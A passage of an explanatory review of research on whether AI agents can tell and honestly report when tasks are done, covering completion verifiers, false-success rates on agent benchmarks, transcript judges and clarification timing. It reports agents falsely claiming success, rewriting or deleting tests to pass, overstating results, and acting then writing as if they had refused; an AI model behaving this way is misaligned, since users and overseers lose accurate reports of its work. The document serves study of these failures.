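| A model that reads the full record | 18 | 64 | 21 |
| The certificate verifier | 0 | 97 | 0 |

The verifier prevented every unsupported ending without reducing the number of jobs that agents finished. It had five more completions than the critic with recovery, but that difference could be due to chance. It accepted all 66 finished starts, so only 31 of its 97 completions came from incomplete ones. In the other 35 incomplete starts, the user avoided an unsupported answer but didn't get a supported one.

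On average, a run under the verifier took 0.9 more decisions, about 4,650 more tokens and 2.3 more seconds than a run under the critic with recovery, and it cost a quarter of a US cent more. That is very little for a question about sales figures, but the tasks were small, and a long job would need many more receipts.

All the tasks were synthetic, and the planted faults closely matched what the verifier checks for. A program that counts records will catch a missing record. Liu's second experiment included three kinds of fault that were not in the first, and the verifier again allowed no unsupported endings in 18 runs, while the critic with recovery allowed 6. But these faults also breached the contract. Neither experiment measures how often real agents make such errors, or how well the verifier handles errors that no contract covers.

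### Work shared among several agents

When agents share a job, each may assume that another has done the missing part. *Auditing Emergent LLM-Agent Collaboration through Cooperation-Obligation Coupling* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with a system called iCORE. It keeps one record of what the agents did and another of the obligations that make up the job, and links the two with evidence. It accepts that the job is done only when approved work covers every required obligation, the parts fit together, and no action still under way could change the outcome.

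A team might try to finish sooner by removing a difficult obligation from the list. iCORE allows this only with valid evidence that the obligation is, for example, a duplicate or irrelevant.

iCORE's final performance was 15.1 percentage points higher in controlled runs, and 31.0 points higher with real language models, than that of a version that collected the same information but never intervened. The interventions included moving work to more suitable agents, so the gains don't come from the stopping rule alone. The guarantee that a finished job is correct depends on the quality of the validators, which each application's developer has to supply.

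### Who writes the contract

Every one of these designs needs a statement of what "done" means, and they get it from different places.

| Design | What decides | Where the terms come from |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code's goal command | A second model that reads the conversation | The user's condition |
| LongHorizon-Harness | A second model that inspects the result | A manager model, after each round |
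| Goal-Autopilot | Tests that the harness runs | A model, before the work starts |
| Evidence-Carrying Termination | A fixed program | A contract that the agent can't edit |
| iCORE | Validators that examine evidence | The application's developer, with obligations added as work proceeds |

In Liu's experiments, the contracts came with the generated tasks. A user who asks an agent to "sort out the customer accounts" has no such contract, and writing one could take longer than doing the job. If a model writes the contract instead, the model's misunderstandings become part of the check.

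In Deng's early trials, a weak model planned a task that asked for a file named hello.py but wrote checks for hellopy.py. In another task, the user wanted a program to reject five kinds of dangerous file path, and the model wrote a check for only a single error. The agent passed these checks and declared both tasks done. Deng then added a 61-line script that compares the file names and key terms in the plan with those in the request. The script stopped the false successes, but the model completed none of its seven tasks with it, compared with two without it. In a later pilot with a stricter audit, 7 of 35 runs never started, although the agent would have succeeded.

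Practitioners have found ways to make model-written terms more useful. Trail of Bits' *How we use /goal to find bugs in Patch the Planet* (2026) describes how the security company, working with OpenAI, used Codex to look for faults in well-known open-source software. Its engineers give Codex a description of the threats that matter and let it draft the goal. Before the run begins, they ask it how a model could meet that goal without doing the work, and have it close those gaps. Nous Research, which makes an agent called Hermes, offers a single command that drafts the goal and starts the work. This saves time but gives the user less opportunity to correct the draft.

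The terms can also come from what the user has already told the agent. *TellOnce* (Zhou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) turns a user's corrections, such as a request to delete temporary files before finishing, into checks for later tasks. (An earlier version, *Getting Better at Working With You*, called the system TRACE.) For each check, a model writes examples of compliance and violation, and a separate model call labels them without seeing the intended labels. The system activates the check only if the two sets of labels agree and the check handles every example correctly.

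The researchers tested this on 19 coding tasks taken from real disputes between users and agents. On average, six models followed 31.6% of the users' preferences without reminders, 54.0% when the relevant rules were in the prompt, and 70.1% when the system also checked compliance. An agent can have a rule in its prompt and still finish without following it, which is a good argument for checking. But corrections accumulate only after something has gone wrong, so they can't supply the contract for a new kind of job.

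### Passing the check without doing the job

An agent can meet the terms of a goal without doing what the user wanted. The agent that moved a shop's customers to new account numbers and rewrote the tests to expect them would satisfy any rule that the tests must pass, and so could an agent that deleted a failing test. Anthropic gives "no other test file is modified" as an example of a constraint to include in a goal, but users can only rule out the loopholes they think of.

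Trail of Bits found that Codex tended to skip parts of a codebase even when told to read all of it. The company built a tool that records which lines the agent has read. When its engineers asked Codex for both bugs and wide coverage of the code in zlib, a data-compression library, it concentrated on coverage and did poorly at finding bugs. They got better results by dividing the code among several runs, each with a single goal. The risk that an agent satisfies only the measurable part of a task grows if developers also reward models in training for passing the check.

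A completion check based on the task score alone can miss violations of the user's preferences. On one benchmark used by Zhou and colleagues, GPT-5.6 Sol without any memory of the user's corrections scored 77.8 on the tasks while violating every applicable preference. With the learned checks, violations fell to 39.2%, but the task score rose only to 78.5.

Defenders reply that an agent judging its own work can miss the user's aim too, and leaves no record of what it verified. With a separate check, the user at least knows which questions remain. If a certificate shows that a total includes all three months, the user can concentrate on whether sales was the right thing to measure. Liu claims only that a certificate in Evidence-Carrying Termination shows that the recorded evidence supports the answer, provided that the contract is adequate and the software fills the ledger faithfully. It doesn't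 show that the records are true.

Combining several imperfect checks can also catch errors that one check would miss. When Trail of Bits searched for bugs in the compiler for the Rust programming language, it had one model judge whether a reported bug was a real security risk. A different model then examined the demonstration of the bug, and a report went forward only if both models approved it. A person made the final selection before anything went to the maintainers. Combining checks works best when the judges make different mistakes, which is one reason to use different models.

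### Work that has no test

Much of what people ask of agents has no measurable end state. Sean Brownell, solutions director at the software company Sprinklr, supports keeping the judging separate from the work. But he told VentureBeat that the method suits migrations, broken tests and backlogs best, and that when work calls for design judgement, a person should decide whether it is done. A second model can give an opinion on whether a logo looks right or a letter has the right tone, but the user can't verify that opinion any more easily than the agent's own.

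Vague terms can also keep an agent going indefinitely. Trail of Bits says "find bugs in [X]" was one of the worst goals its engineers wrote. Codex had no way to tell when it was done, so it kept reporting bugs of no practical importance. Terms that were too exact also failed. When the engineers gave Codex the precise cause of a known bug and asked for similar ones, it found nothing. When they described the type of bug in one sentence, it found many, nine of which they reported.

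A demonstration can prove that a bug exists, but no short test can prove that a large program has none. Trail of Bits therefore treats "no bugs found" as an intermediate result and tells the agent to continue. This rule makes sense when serious bugs are likely, but in a program without any, the agent could never finish and would have to stop at a limit on time or money.

Defenders of separate checks respond that a program can often verify part of such work. For a report on 40 files, a program can confirm that all 40 appear in it and that every quoted figure matches its source, while the user judges whether the conclusions are sensible. Similarly, when Zhou and colleagues can't build a reliable check for a clear rule, they leave the rule in the agent's instructions as guidance. If a check lacks the evidence to reach a verdict, the system records "unknown", which doesn't count as compliance.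 An agent whose report has been partly checked could return it as ready for review, list what the program checked, and let the user decide whether the work is complete.

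## Can agents tell whether they have finished?

An instruction to keep working until the task is complete helps only if the agent can tell when the task is complete. An instruction not to go beyond the request has the same weakness, because an agent that doesn't notice that the requested change works will keep changing things. People who want a separate completion check doubt that agents can tell when they have finished. If agents can, most such checks only add delay and expense.

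An agent can look reliable even if it never judges whether it has finished. Suppose it succeeds at 90 of 100 jobs and announces success after all 100. Its closing message is right 90% of the time, but the user learns nothing from it because the agent writes the same message when it fails. Researchers therefore often report the share of failed runs in which the agent claims success. That share can be high even if users see few false claims, because the agent may seldom fail.

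### False success in customer service and personal apps

In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (June 2026), Laksh Advani of the University of Colorado measured false success on two benchmarks. In the first, tau2-bench, the agent works in customer service for an airline, a shop or a telecom company, and a second model plays the customer. After each conversation, a program checks whether the company's database matches the state the task called for. Advani collected 9,876 published runs by eight models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, of which 1,730 had failed.

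Advani sorted the failed runs by searching each closing message for two sets of phrases. Phrases such as "successfully" or "has been processed" counted as completion claims. Phrases such as "I cannot", or an announcement that a human would take over, counted as admissions of failure. A failed run with only a claim was labelled a false success (616 runs), one with only an admission was an honest failure (753), and one with both or neither was ambiguous (361). A human reviewer checked a sample of 200 labels and agreed with 91.5% of them.

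| Setting | Runs | Failures | False successes, share of failures | False successes, share of all runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 1,797 | 393 | 45% | about 10% |
| Retail | 4,029 | 895 | 47–48% | about 10% |
| Telecom | 4,050 | 442 | 3% | about 0.4% |
| Together | 9,876 | 1,730 | 36% | about 6% |

Unlike a researcher who studies failures, a customer sees a completion claim and wants to know whether to believe it. If nearly all of the 8,146 successful runs also ended with a claim, about 7% of all claims were false.

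False successes made up 13% of GPT-5.2's failures, 30% to 35% of the two Claude models' and 79% of Qwen3-Max-Thinking's. The Qwen model writes out long reasoning before it answers. Advani read its false successes and found arguments in that reasoning that the requested action should have worked, but no attempt to look up whether it had.

In telecom, the simulated customer can check independently whether a fix has worked. Agents may make fewer false claims when someone else can check them, but Advani treats this as a hypothesis because the telecom figure rests on 15 false successes in a single setting, and telecom tasks differ from the rest in other ways too. Labelling probably doesn't explain the whole difference, because the share would still be only 21% if every ambiguous telecom failure were really a false success.

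In the second benchmark, AppWorld, agents carry out tasks in simulated email, payment, music and shopping apps. An agent finishes by writing "success" or "fail" in a status field, so the label doesn't depend on its choice of words. Two of the four agent designs wrote "success" whenever they filled in the field, and Advani left them out. The other two gave a status in 1,879 failed runs, and in 1,425 of those (75.8%) the status was "success".

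The 75.8% figure excludes 1,042 runs in which the same two designs stopped without writing a status. Counting those runs as failures too lowers the share of failures reported as successes to about 49%. For a user, these agents compare even worse with customer service agents than 75.8% suggests. About 71% of their 2,014 "success" claims were false, against roughly 7% in tau2-bench. This is mainly because the agents with the higher rate seldom succeeded. They ran on GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo, Llama 3 and DeepSeek Coder, all from 2024 or earlier.

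When agents failed AppWorld tasks, they falsely claimed success 88.2% of the time at the lowest level of difficulty, compared with 70.1% at the highest. On the easy tasks, agents that falsely claimed success had made an average of 23 calls to the apps, while those that admitted failure had made 37. Many agents seem to have looked around only briefly before declaring the task done.

### Judges that read the transcript

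A company may want a second model to read each conversation and flag likely false successes. Advani tested such judges using AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). The judge scores each run on how likely it is to be a false success. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen false success gets a higher score than a randomly chosen real success, with ties counting as half. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and perfect ordering gives 1. Suppose two false successes get scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and two real successes get 0.6 and 0.2. The judge orders three of the four possible pairs correctly, so its AUROC is 0.75.

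Advani tested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Llama 3.3 70B, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini as judges on tau2-bench, each with five different prompts. Sonnet 4.5 scored highest, at 0.64, and most results were between 0.48 and 0.58. Advani also gave three of the judges the full task specification, including the actions the agent should have taken. Sonnet 4.5 still scored only 0.63, although it could have compared the expected actions with the agent's tool calls one by one.

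According to Advani, the judges take confident language as evidence that the work is done. On a scale from 0 to 1, three of them rated the likelihood of failure 0.27 to 0.36 lower for runs that ended with a confident claim than for runs that ended with an admission of failure. This is partly reasonable, since an agent that admits failure has usually failed. The stronger evidence is that Sonnet 4.5's AUROC rose from 0.58 to 0.64 when Advani deleted the closing message. But the gain was small, and DeepSeek-R1 did slightly worse without the message, so confident endings can't fully explain the judges' errors.

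Simple text classifiers did much better. They count the words and pairs of words in a run, give more weight to the unusual ones, and learn from labelled examples which are associated with false success. On tasks not in the training examples, two such classifiers reached AUROCs of 0.83 and 0.85, and a neural network with 184 million parameters did no better.

Suppose such a classifier screens 1,000 runs, 70 of them false successes and the rest real ones, and flags the 100 most suspicious. At the rates Advani measured, it would catch 50 of the false successes, miss 20, and wrongly flag 50 real successes. A company could have people check the 100 flagged runs, but it couldn't automatically cancel every flagged refund.

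Advani reports that the best judge, also flagging 10% of runs, found only 13% of the false successes, compared with the classifier's 72%. This comparison is unfair to the judge because the published figures imply that about 45% of the runs in its test were false successes, compared with about 7% in the classifier's test. Even a perfect judge could have caught only about 22% of them by flagging a tenth of the runs. AUROC is a fairer measure because it doesn't depend on how common false successes are, and the classifier still scores clearly higher, at 0.83 against the judge's 0.64.

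Advani labelled the false successes by their wording, so a classifier that reads the same wording might only be detecting the phrases used to label them. But hiding the 30 most useful words from the classifier barely changed its score, and a version without the closing message did almost as well as one given only that message.

On AppWorld, a classifier that read only the sequence of calls scored 0.95 at telling false successes from honest failures, while no judge scored above 0.54. The status field already shows which is which. Users need to know whether a reported success is true or false, and the test doesn't show whether the classifier or the judges can tell.

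The classifiers also work less well in a setting they weren't trained on. When Advani trained them on airline conversations and tested them on retail ones, or the reverse, the AUROC fell to about 0.7. Adding 50 to 100 labelled examples of each kind from the new setting raised it to around 0.8. To label those examples properly, someone has to check the records to see what happened, and a company that can easily do this for every run doesn't need the classifier.

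### Reaching the goal and reporting it

An agent can also finish a task without noticing, as some did when Chen and colleagues (May 2026) tested them in simulated houses. Each agent saw only the view from its own camera and got no signal that an action had worked. It had to end each of 1,000 episodes with a report, such as "success", "fail" or "off". W is the share of episodes in which the house ended in the required state, and B is the share in which the agent also ended with a matching report.

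W − B is work that the agent did without correctly announcing it. Doubao-Seed-1.8 and InternVL3.5-38B had almost the same W, but their B scores differed by 19.7 percentage points.

InternVL3.5-38B ran out of steps without submitting a report in 66.1% of all episodes, including about half of those in which it had reached the goal. After reaching the goal, it mostly moved around the house. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4 made the opposite mistake, submitting reports that contradicted the state of the house in 54.0% and 69.9% of episodes, respectively.

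A small W − B can therefore be misleading. Claude Sonnet 4's was only 4.1 points because it rarely reached the goal, so it had little finished work that it could fail to report. It made more than three false reports for every verified success. Gemini 3.1 Pro had a difference of 1.3 points and more than two verified successes for every false report.

When agents correctly reported success, they did so within about two steps of reaching the goal, so slow recognition was seldom the problem. Depending on the model, 65% to 88% of false claims of success came when the agent had made no progress, meaning that it hadn't moved closer to the object or changed anything relevant, so most were not near misses. Chen and colleagues note that the model may have misjudged the situation or may just use the report to end the episode, but their data don't show which.

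The researchers then tested whether better execution would also improve the reports. They told the agents when an object was out of reach or the path was blocked, but not whether the task was done. Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded more often (W rose by 13.9 points) and reported nearly all the extra successes (B rose by 13.0). Claude Sonnet 4's share of episodes with false reports fell by 23 percentage points, but it ran out of steps without a report more often. Its B rose by only 0.9 points, so better execution alone wouldn't be enough for some models.

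These conditions are harder than those of most computer work. An agent that repairs a program can run the tests and read the result, whereas the agent in the house has to decide from a picture whether a lamp is on. GPT-5.4 answered correctly in only 72.0% of the episodes where the whole task was to find out the state of an object. Poor image recognition may explain some of these errors.

### Newer models, with conflicting results

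Lyu and colleagues (September 2026) tested newer models as agents that control a two-armed robot through code. Each agent made 75 attempts. They told each agent to end an attempt when the task was complete or it couldn't proceed, and to state whether it had succeeded.

| Agent | Failed attempts | Admitted failure | Claimed success | No claim | False share of all success claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
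| GPT-6 Astra in Codex | 20 | 14 | 3 | 3 | 5% (3 of 57) |
| Claude Opus 5 in the researchers' harness | 38 | 14 | 13 | 11 | 27% (13 of 49) |
| Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code | 41 | 12 | 11 | 18 | 27% (11 of 41) |

Nearly all the attempts without a claim had hit a limit on tool calls or time, so nobody knows what the agent would have reported. Claude Sonnet 5 made no claim in 70 of its 75 attempts, nearly always for this reason.

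The last column matters most to a user who has just read that the task is done. In the example of the agent that repaired three tests, a check was worth running if the chance of an error was above about 5.6%. With the same costs, it is worth checking every success that Opus 5 reports, while checking Astra's makes hardly any difference.

But Astra claimed success after 3 of only 20 failures (15%), so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 38%.

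*RUIBench* (Bai, Zeng and colleagues, 2026), a later study of robots, found far more false claims from the same model. It tested how Astra in Codex and Claude Opus 5.5 in Claude Code controlled simulated robot arms through 13 interfaces. Astra claimed completion in 70.9% of its failed runs, and Opus 5.5 in 82.1%. Of all completion claims, 21.8% of Astra's and 26.0% of Opus 5.5's were false.

Astra's rate after failures was nearly five times as high as in the earlier study. The tasks and cameras differ, and chance may account for part of the gap. The answer format could matter too. Lyu and colleagues made the agent fill in a field saying whether it had succeeded, while in the later study it could declare the task complete or use a separate command to give up. An agent may be more likely to write "no" in a field than to give up. Nobody has yet compared the two formats on the same tasks.

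Bai and colleagues also tested whether the agents had enough information to detect their failures. For 23 of the tasks, they took the last images the agent had received before a false claim and showed them to a model in a new conversation. The model identified 70.2% of Opus 5.5's false claims as failures, and 80.9% of Astra's. For Astra's claims, the judging model was Astra itself. Opus 5.5 had made 69.7% of its false claims without looking at the scene again, and Astra had made 92.1% of its false claims that way.

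The evidence of failure was often already in the agent's history, and the model could interpret it. In one run on a real robot, an agent placed three dominoes with a single program, never checked the gaps between them, and declared the task complete.

These judges did far better than the ones in customer service, possibly because they were newer or because they saw the end state itself instead of a conversation about it. Hiding the agent's words was not enough on its own, since Advani's judges still scored 0.61 or below when they read only the customer's requests and the tool calls and results. The catch rates also don't show how often the fresh judge would have rejected a real success, and a judge that rejected everything would catch every false claim.

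Still, the results fit Anthropic's remark in its guide to Claude Fable 5 that separate verifiers with a fresh context tend to do better than a model that criticises its own work. They also support the design of LongHorizon-Harness, in which the auditor inspects the result without seeing how the executor produced it.

Checking each step doesn't replace checking the result. Bai and colleagues added automatic checks that told Opus 5.5 when a grasp or a placement had failed. With and without the checks, 16 of 60 runs failed. The agent falsely claimed completion in 14 of those failures without the checks (87.5%) and 13 with them (81.2%). Checks like these can miss errors in the agent's plan, because a robot can place every block where the agent wanted it and still build the wrong house.

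### Tasks that an agent should not finish

Sometimes an agent should finish by reporting that the task can't or shouldn't be done. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents recognise this, using 263 pairs of tasks. In each pair, one task is sound and the other contains a single change that should lead the agent to refuse or ask a question. In one pair, the agent must confirm that a legal presentation is the approved 2024 version and then write a briefing from it. In the altered version, the file is marked 2024 but the official register lists 2025.

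An agent passes a pair only if it handles both versions correctly. An agent that always goes ahead or always refuses passes no pairs. If an agent goes ahead at random with probability p, it passes a pair with probability p(1 − p), which is at most 0.25.

Of 17 models available by May 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 did best, passing 59.5% and 59.4% of pairs. The average was 45.7%. On average, the models handled 80.6% of the sound tasks correctly, but only 59.1% of the altered ones. If these skills were unrelated, we would expect models to pass about 48% of pairs, which is close to the actual average. So a model that is good at doing tasks is not necessarily good at recognising when to stop.

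The models were best at noticing that they lacked a necessary tool, passing 67% of those pairs on average. They did worst when two pieces of evidence contradicted each other, passing 28%. This weakness also matters for judging completion, because an agent that has half finished a job often has evidence both that it is done and that it isn't. For example, the program may start, but the log may contain an error.

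In the altered versions, agents held back and explained why in 59.9% of runs. In 17.8%, they took no harmful action but never told the user about the problem. In 19.7%, they went ahead without objecting. In the remaining 2.6%, the most troubling cases, the agent carried out the action and then wrote as if it had refused. Seven models cancelled a flight before pointing out that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other.

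Some problems became apparent only during the work. In 74% of the runs where agents mishandled one of these, a tool result had already revealed the problem, and the agent went ahead anyway. As with the robots, better access to information wouldn't have prevented most of these errors. The models also weren't clearly more careful when the task was to change data or send something. They handled 58.5% of those altered tasks correctly, compared with 61.8% of the ones that only required a report.

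Liu and colleagues count asking the user a question as a correct response, so their scores combine recognising an impossible task with knowing when to ask. They ran each task only once per model and had GPT-5.4 judge the closing messages.

One explanation for the results is that benchmarks reward agents for going ahead. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian (2026) argue in *What Benchmarks Don't Measure* that task-completion scores don't measure whether the agent should have proceeded at all. A developer who picks the model with the highest completion score may therefore pick one that rarely stops. Rewards in training can also make a model less likely to stop.

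### Accounts of long work

In open-ended work, agents' false reports are more often exaggerations than outright untruths. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment by the research group Epoch AI in which agents tried to invent a method for training language models. The agents' best attempt achieved 15% of the gain from a recent method by human researchers that the models had never seen, but their write-ups overstated what they had found. A reader couldn't correct such a write-up with a simple test, because the agents had run experiments and obtained a gain.

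The strongest evidence that agents can do better comes from Anthropic's tests of instructions it recommends for Claude Fable 5. These tell the model to check every claim in a progress report against a tool result from the same session, report only work for which it has evidence, label anything it hasn't verified, and disclose failed tests and skipped steps. In Anthropic's tests, the instructions "nearly eliminated" fabricated status reports, even on tasks designed to provoke them.

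If a few sentences in the prompt can have this effect, the model must often be able to tell a supported claim from an unsupported one, but doesn't check unless told to. In the robot experiments, too, agents rarely looked again before declaring success.

But Anthropic gives no figures, so it is unclear how common the fabricated reports were before or how many remained. The company was also testing its own model. An agent can also report false success without fabricating anything. It can cite a test result that its last edit has made out of date, or misread the request and still have evidence for every statement in its report. Agents that overlook a contradiction in a tool result may overlook it again when they audit their claims.

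The model also decides for itself whether it has followed the instruction. Evidence-Carrying Termination requires much the same evidence but has a program check it. However, the instruction takes almost no effort to add, and it works for reports that no program could check.

### What a better measurement would look like

None of these studies shows how often current models misreport their results on the long coding and office jobs that people now give them. The customer service runs used older models, the tests of the newest models mostly involved controlling robots, and Anthropic published no numbers.

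A useful study would begin by recording separately whether the agent completed the task and whether it claimed to have done so. *MCAIR* (2026), a paper on detecting false reports from a model's internal signals, makes this comparison and counts an honest admission of failure as faithful, just like a true claim of success. Researchers could verify completion with hidden checks of the files or records, and require every run to end with an explicit verdict so that they don't have to guess from the wording. Some tasks should be impossible, so that an agent can't score well by always claiming success.

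Results should include raw counts, because the share of failures that end in a completion claim can rise while the number of false claims falls. When Bai and colleagues let Opus 5.5 write programs instead of issuing single actions, it failed in 22 of 90 runs instead of 38, and its false claims fell from 27 to 19. A user would have been better off with the programs, even though the share of failures that ended in a completion claim rose from 71.1% to 86.4%, which could be mistaken for a decline in honesty.

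The study would also need many failures. With 400 of them, an estimated false success rate of 15% would be accurate to within about 3.5 percentage points. An agent that fails one time in ten would need about 4,000 runs to produce that many failures, which is expensive if each run takes hours. Researchers could save money by choosing tasks on which the agent fails about half the time, though it might judge its work on easier tasks differently.

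Researchers should then run each task in three ways: with no special instruction, with an instruction to audit every claim, and with a fresh copy of the model inspecting the result. They would have to count both how many false claims the fresh copy catches and how often it rejects finished work. If the audit instruction alone removed most false claims, users could let agents end their own runs wherever mistakes are easy to fix. If false claims remained common and the fresh copy caught most of them while rarely rejecting finished work, a separate check would be worthwhile even when it uses the same model.

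## Do agents ask at the right moments?

People who want agents to consult the user assume that an agent notices what is missing while an answer can still help, while those who want agents to keep working assume that it can usually pick a sensible interpretation, state it and let the user correct it later. In 2026, several research groups tested these assumptions by removing details from complete requests and watching what agents did.

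### Removing details from a task

Pu, Lee and colleagues at the data company Scale AI built the test in *LHAW* (2026) from three existing benchmarks. MCP-Atlas tests how well agents use outside tools, TheAgentCompany simulates office work at a software company, and SWE-Bench Pro consists of real programming problems. The researchers chose tasks that models could at least partly complete when given the full request, so that later failures would mostly come from the missing detail.

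A language model split each request into single pieces of information and rated how much harm a wrong guess about each would do and how easily an agent could guess it right. The researchers favoured details that were both important and hard to guess, and the model rewrote the request without one or two of them. One original request asked the agent to calculate each employee's total earnings from an attendance file and a list of salary rates, and to save the results in a spreadsheet. The altered request named the same files and spreadsheet columns but didn't mention the calculation.

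The missing details are of four kinds.

| Kind | What the agent doesn't know | Example of a request with such a gap |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | What to produce, or what counts as done | "Write the summary" (for whom, and how long?) |
| Constraint | The rules and limits that apply | "Book a reasonable flight" (at what price?) |
| Input | Which data, file or system to use | "Use the latest dataset" (which one?) |
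| Context | Background that the user takes for granted | "Send the report to the team" (which team?) |

To find out whether a gap mattered, the researchers ran agents on each altered task several times without letting them ask questions. They then sorted the tasks into three classes:

- **Outcome-critical:** every run failed.
- **Divergent:** at least one run succeeded, but the runs ended differently.
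- **Benign:** every run ended in the same successful result.

The researchers discarded requests that had turned into a different task. For example, if a request for all users aged 18 to 34 loses the age range, an agent can sensibly return all users. The final set contains 285 altered tasks, of which 121 are outcome-critical, 94 divergent and 70 benign. The researchers chose this mix, so it doesn't show how often real requests have harmful gaps.

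### What asking recovered

Pu and colleagues then gave the agents a tool for questioning a simulated user who knew the missing detail. The prompt warned that the task might lack critical information and told the agents to ask for it. The table shows the share of tasks that agents solved in at least one of three attempts, averaged over four or five models.

| Benchmark | Complete request | Detail removed, no questions | Detail removed, questions allowed |
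|---|---|---|---|
| MCP-Atlas | 96% | 44% | 73% |
| TheAgentCompany | 66% | 30% | 37% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 91% | 73% | 79% |

Asking recovered more than half of the loss on MCP-Atlas, but only about a fifth on TheAgentCompany and a third on SWE-Bench Pro. Most of the benefit on MCP-Atlas came from the outcome-critical tasks, where the average success rate rose from about 10% to just over 60%. The starting rate was low partly because the researchers classed tasks as outcome-critical when agents failed them without the detail. On the benign tasks, the average was 94% with or without questions.

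The models differed widely in how often they asked. GPT-5.2 asked in 81% to 97% of runs, depending on the benchmark. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 73% of runs on MCP-Atlas but in only 11% on SWE-Bench Pro, where Gemini 3 Flash never asked. On MCP-Atlas, GPT-5.2 and Sonnet 4.5 each solved 32 more tasks out of 100 when they could ask, but Sonnet 4.5 needed about six questions for each extra task solved and GPT-5.2 about fourteen. On SWE-Bench Pro, however, GPT-5.2 benefited from asking more often. Its success rate rose from 69% to 91% when it could ask, while Sonnet 4.5's stayed at 79%.

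Telling the agent about the user also changed how often it asked. In 300 runs on MCP-Atlas, Sonnet 4.5 asked 266 questions when the prompt described a user waiting in a live session to answer. It asked 124, less than half as many, when the prompt described a busy executive whom it should interrupt only to avoid a factual failure. The partial credit gained by asking fell by only about a third, from 25.6 to 16.7 points, so the model seems to have dropped mainly its less useful questions. This supports telling an agent whether the user is available, as long as the description is true.

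### Answers supplied on a schedule

A run in which an agent asks late or not at all doesn't show how much an earlier answer would have helped. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026), Gulati, Gupta and colleagues at the consultancy PricewaterhouseCoopers therefore controlled when agents received the missing details. They took 84 of the altered tasks from Pu and colleagues, removed the agents' tool for asking, and used software to insert the missing detail as a message from the user, such as "By the way, please give me the result in CSV format."

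The message arrived 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the way through the run, based on the number of steps the same model had needed with the complete request. For comparison, the researchers also ran each task with the complete request and with no answer. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash attempted each task three times under each of the seven conditions, and DeepSeek V3.2 did so only on MCP-Atlas. There were 6,048 runs in total.

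The researchers expected late answers to be worth less because the agent has already built on a guess. They express this as a bound:

V(t) ≤ V(0) × (1 − C(t))

Here V(t) is the value of an answer that arrives at time t, and V(0) is its value at the start. C(t), the commitment, is the share of the actions taken so far that depend on the missing detail. Suppose an answer at the start would raise the chance of success by 40 percentage points. Once three quarters of the agent's actions depend on the missing detail, an answer would raise it by at most 10 points.

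Gulati and colleagues expected commitment to rise quickly when the goal is missing, because nearly every action depends on what the agent is trying to produce. They expected it to rise more steadily when an input is missing, because an agent can do some of the work without the input and may find it while exploring.

The bound assumes that the agent can't undo what it has done. An agent that has written a program for the wrong file format can rewrite it, so a late answer may be worth more than the bound allows. The researchers measured how the value of an answer changed over time but didn't measure commitment itself, so their experiment doesn't test the bound directly.

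The table gives the share of tasks solved in at least one of three attempts. A "pair" is one task attempted by one model. The table leaves out missing context because it had only 5 pairs on MCP-Atlas and 12 on SWE-Bench Pro. It also leaves out missing constraints on TheAgentCompany because no agent solved any of those tasks.

| Benchmark and missing detail | Pairs | Complete request | No answer | Answer at 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% |
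|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCP-Atlas, goal | 18 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.78 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.39 |
| MCP-Atlas, input | 28 | 0.57 | 0.33 | 0.46 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.25 |
| MCP-Atlas, constraint | 23 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.17 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| TheAgentCompany, goal | 65 | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.11 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.12 |
| TheAgentCompany, input | 50 | 0.29 | 0.19 | 0.23 | 0.21 | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
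| SWE-Bench Pro, goal | 21 | 0.83 | 0.46 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.71 |
| SWE-Bench Pro, input | 24 | 0.83 | 0.63 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.75 |
| SWE-Bench Pro, constraint | 31 | 0.81 | 0.56 | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.68 |

The timing of clarification had the clearest effect on MCP-Atlas tasks with missing goals. Agents that learned the goal 10% of the way through a task did almost as well as those that had known it from the start. At 30%, most of the benefit was gone, and by 70% none remained. In one task, the user wanted data in a format suitable for a spreadsheet, meaning CSV, but the models assumed JSON. When the correction came halfway through, two of the three models had to discard three to five steps of work. By 90%, all three had finished in the wrong format.

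These runs last only 6 to 20 steps, so the 10% mark falls on the first or second step. In the shortest tasks, the 10% and 30% marks fall on the same step. The result therefore supports asking about the goal before starting or almost immediately afterwards.

Gulati and colleagues also conclude that an answer about a missing input stays useful until about half-way, but that limit is little more than a guess. On MCP-Atlas, agents that got the answer at 50% scored 0.36, compared with 0.33 for those that never got it. With 28 pairs, that difference amounts to less than one pair. The latest statistically significant benefit came at 30%, and only for missing goals and constraints in outcome-critical tasks. The researchers found no significant benefit for inputs at any point, although the scores for inputs do decline more gently than those for goals.

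### Is a late answer worse than none?

The paper's results don't support the claim in its abstract that an answer of any kind leaves the agent worse off than never asking if it comes after the middle of the run. On SWE-Bench Pro, agents that got the answer 90% of the way through the run did better than agents that got none, by 0.25 for goals and 0.12 for inputs and constraints. On MCP-Atlas, late answers about goals and constraints made almost no difference. Late answers about inputs went with a lower score, 0.25 against 0.33, but the difference is about two pairs.

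Late answers may have remained useful on SWE-Bench Pro because an agent can reopen a file and change its code. If so, the result supports persistence when work is easy to redo. But some of these tasks took a single step when the request was complete, so all five answers arrived at the same moment for those tasks. The inserted message may also have drawn more attention to the missing detail than the complete request did. That could explain why agents given a missing input at 10% solved every task, while those with the complete request solved 83%, although with so few pairs the difference could also be due to chance.

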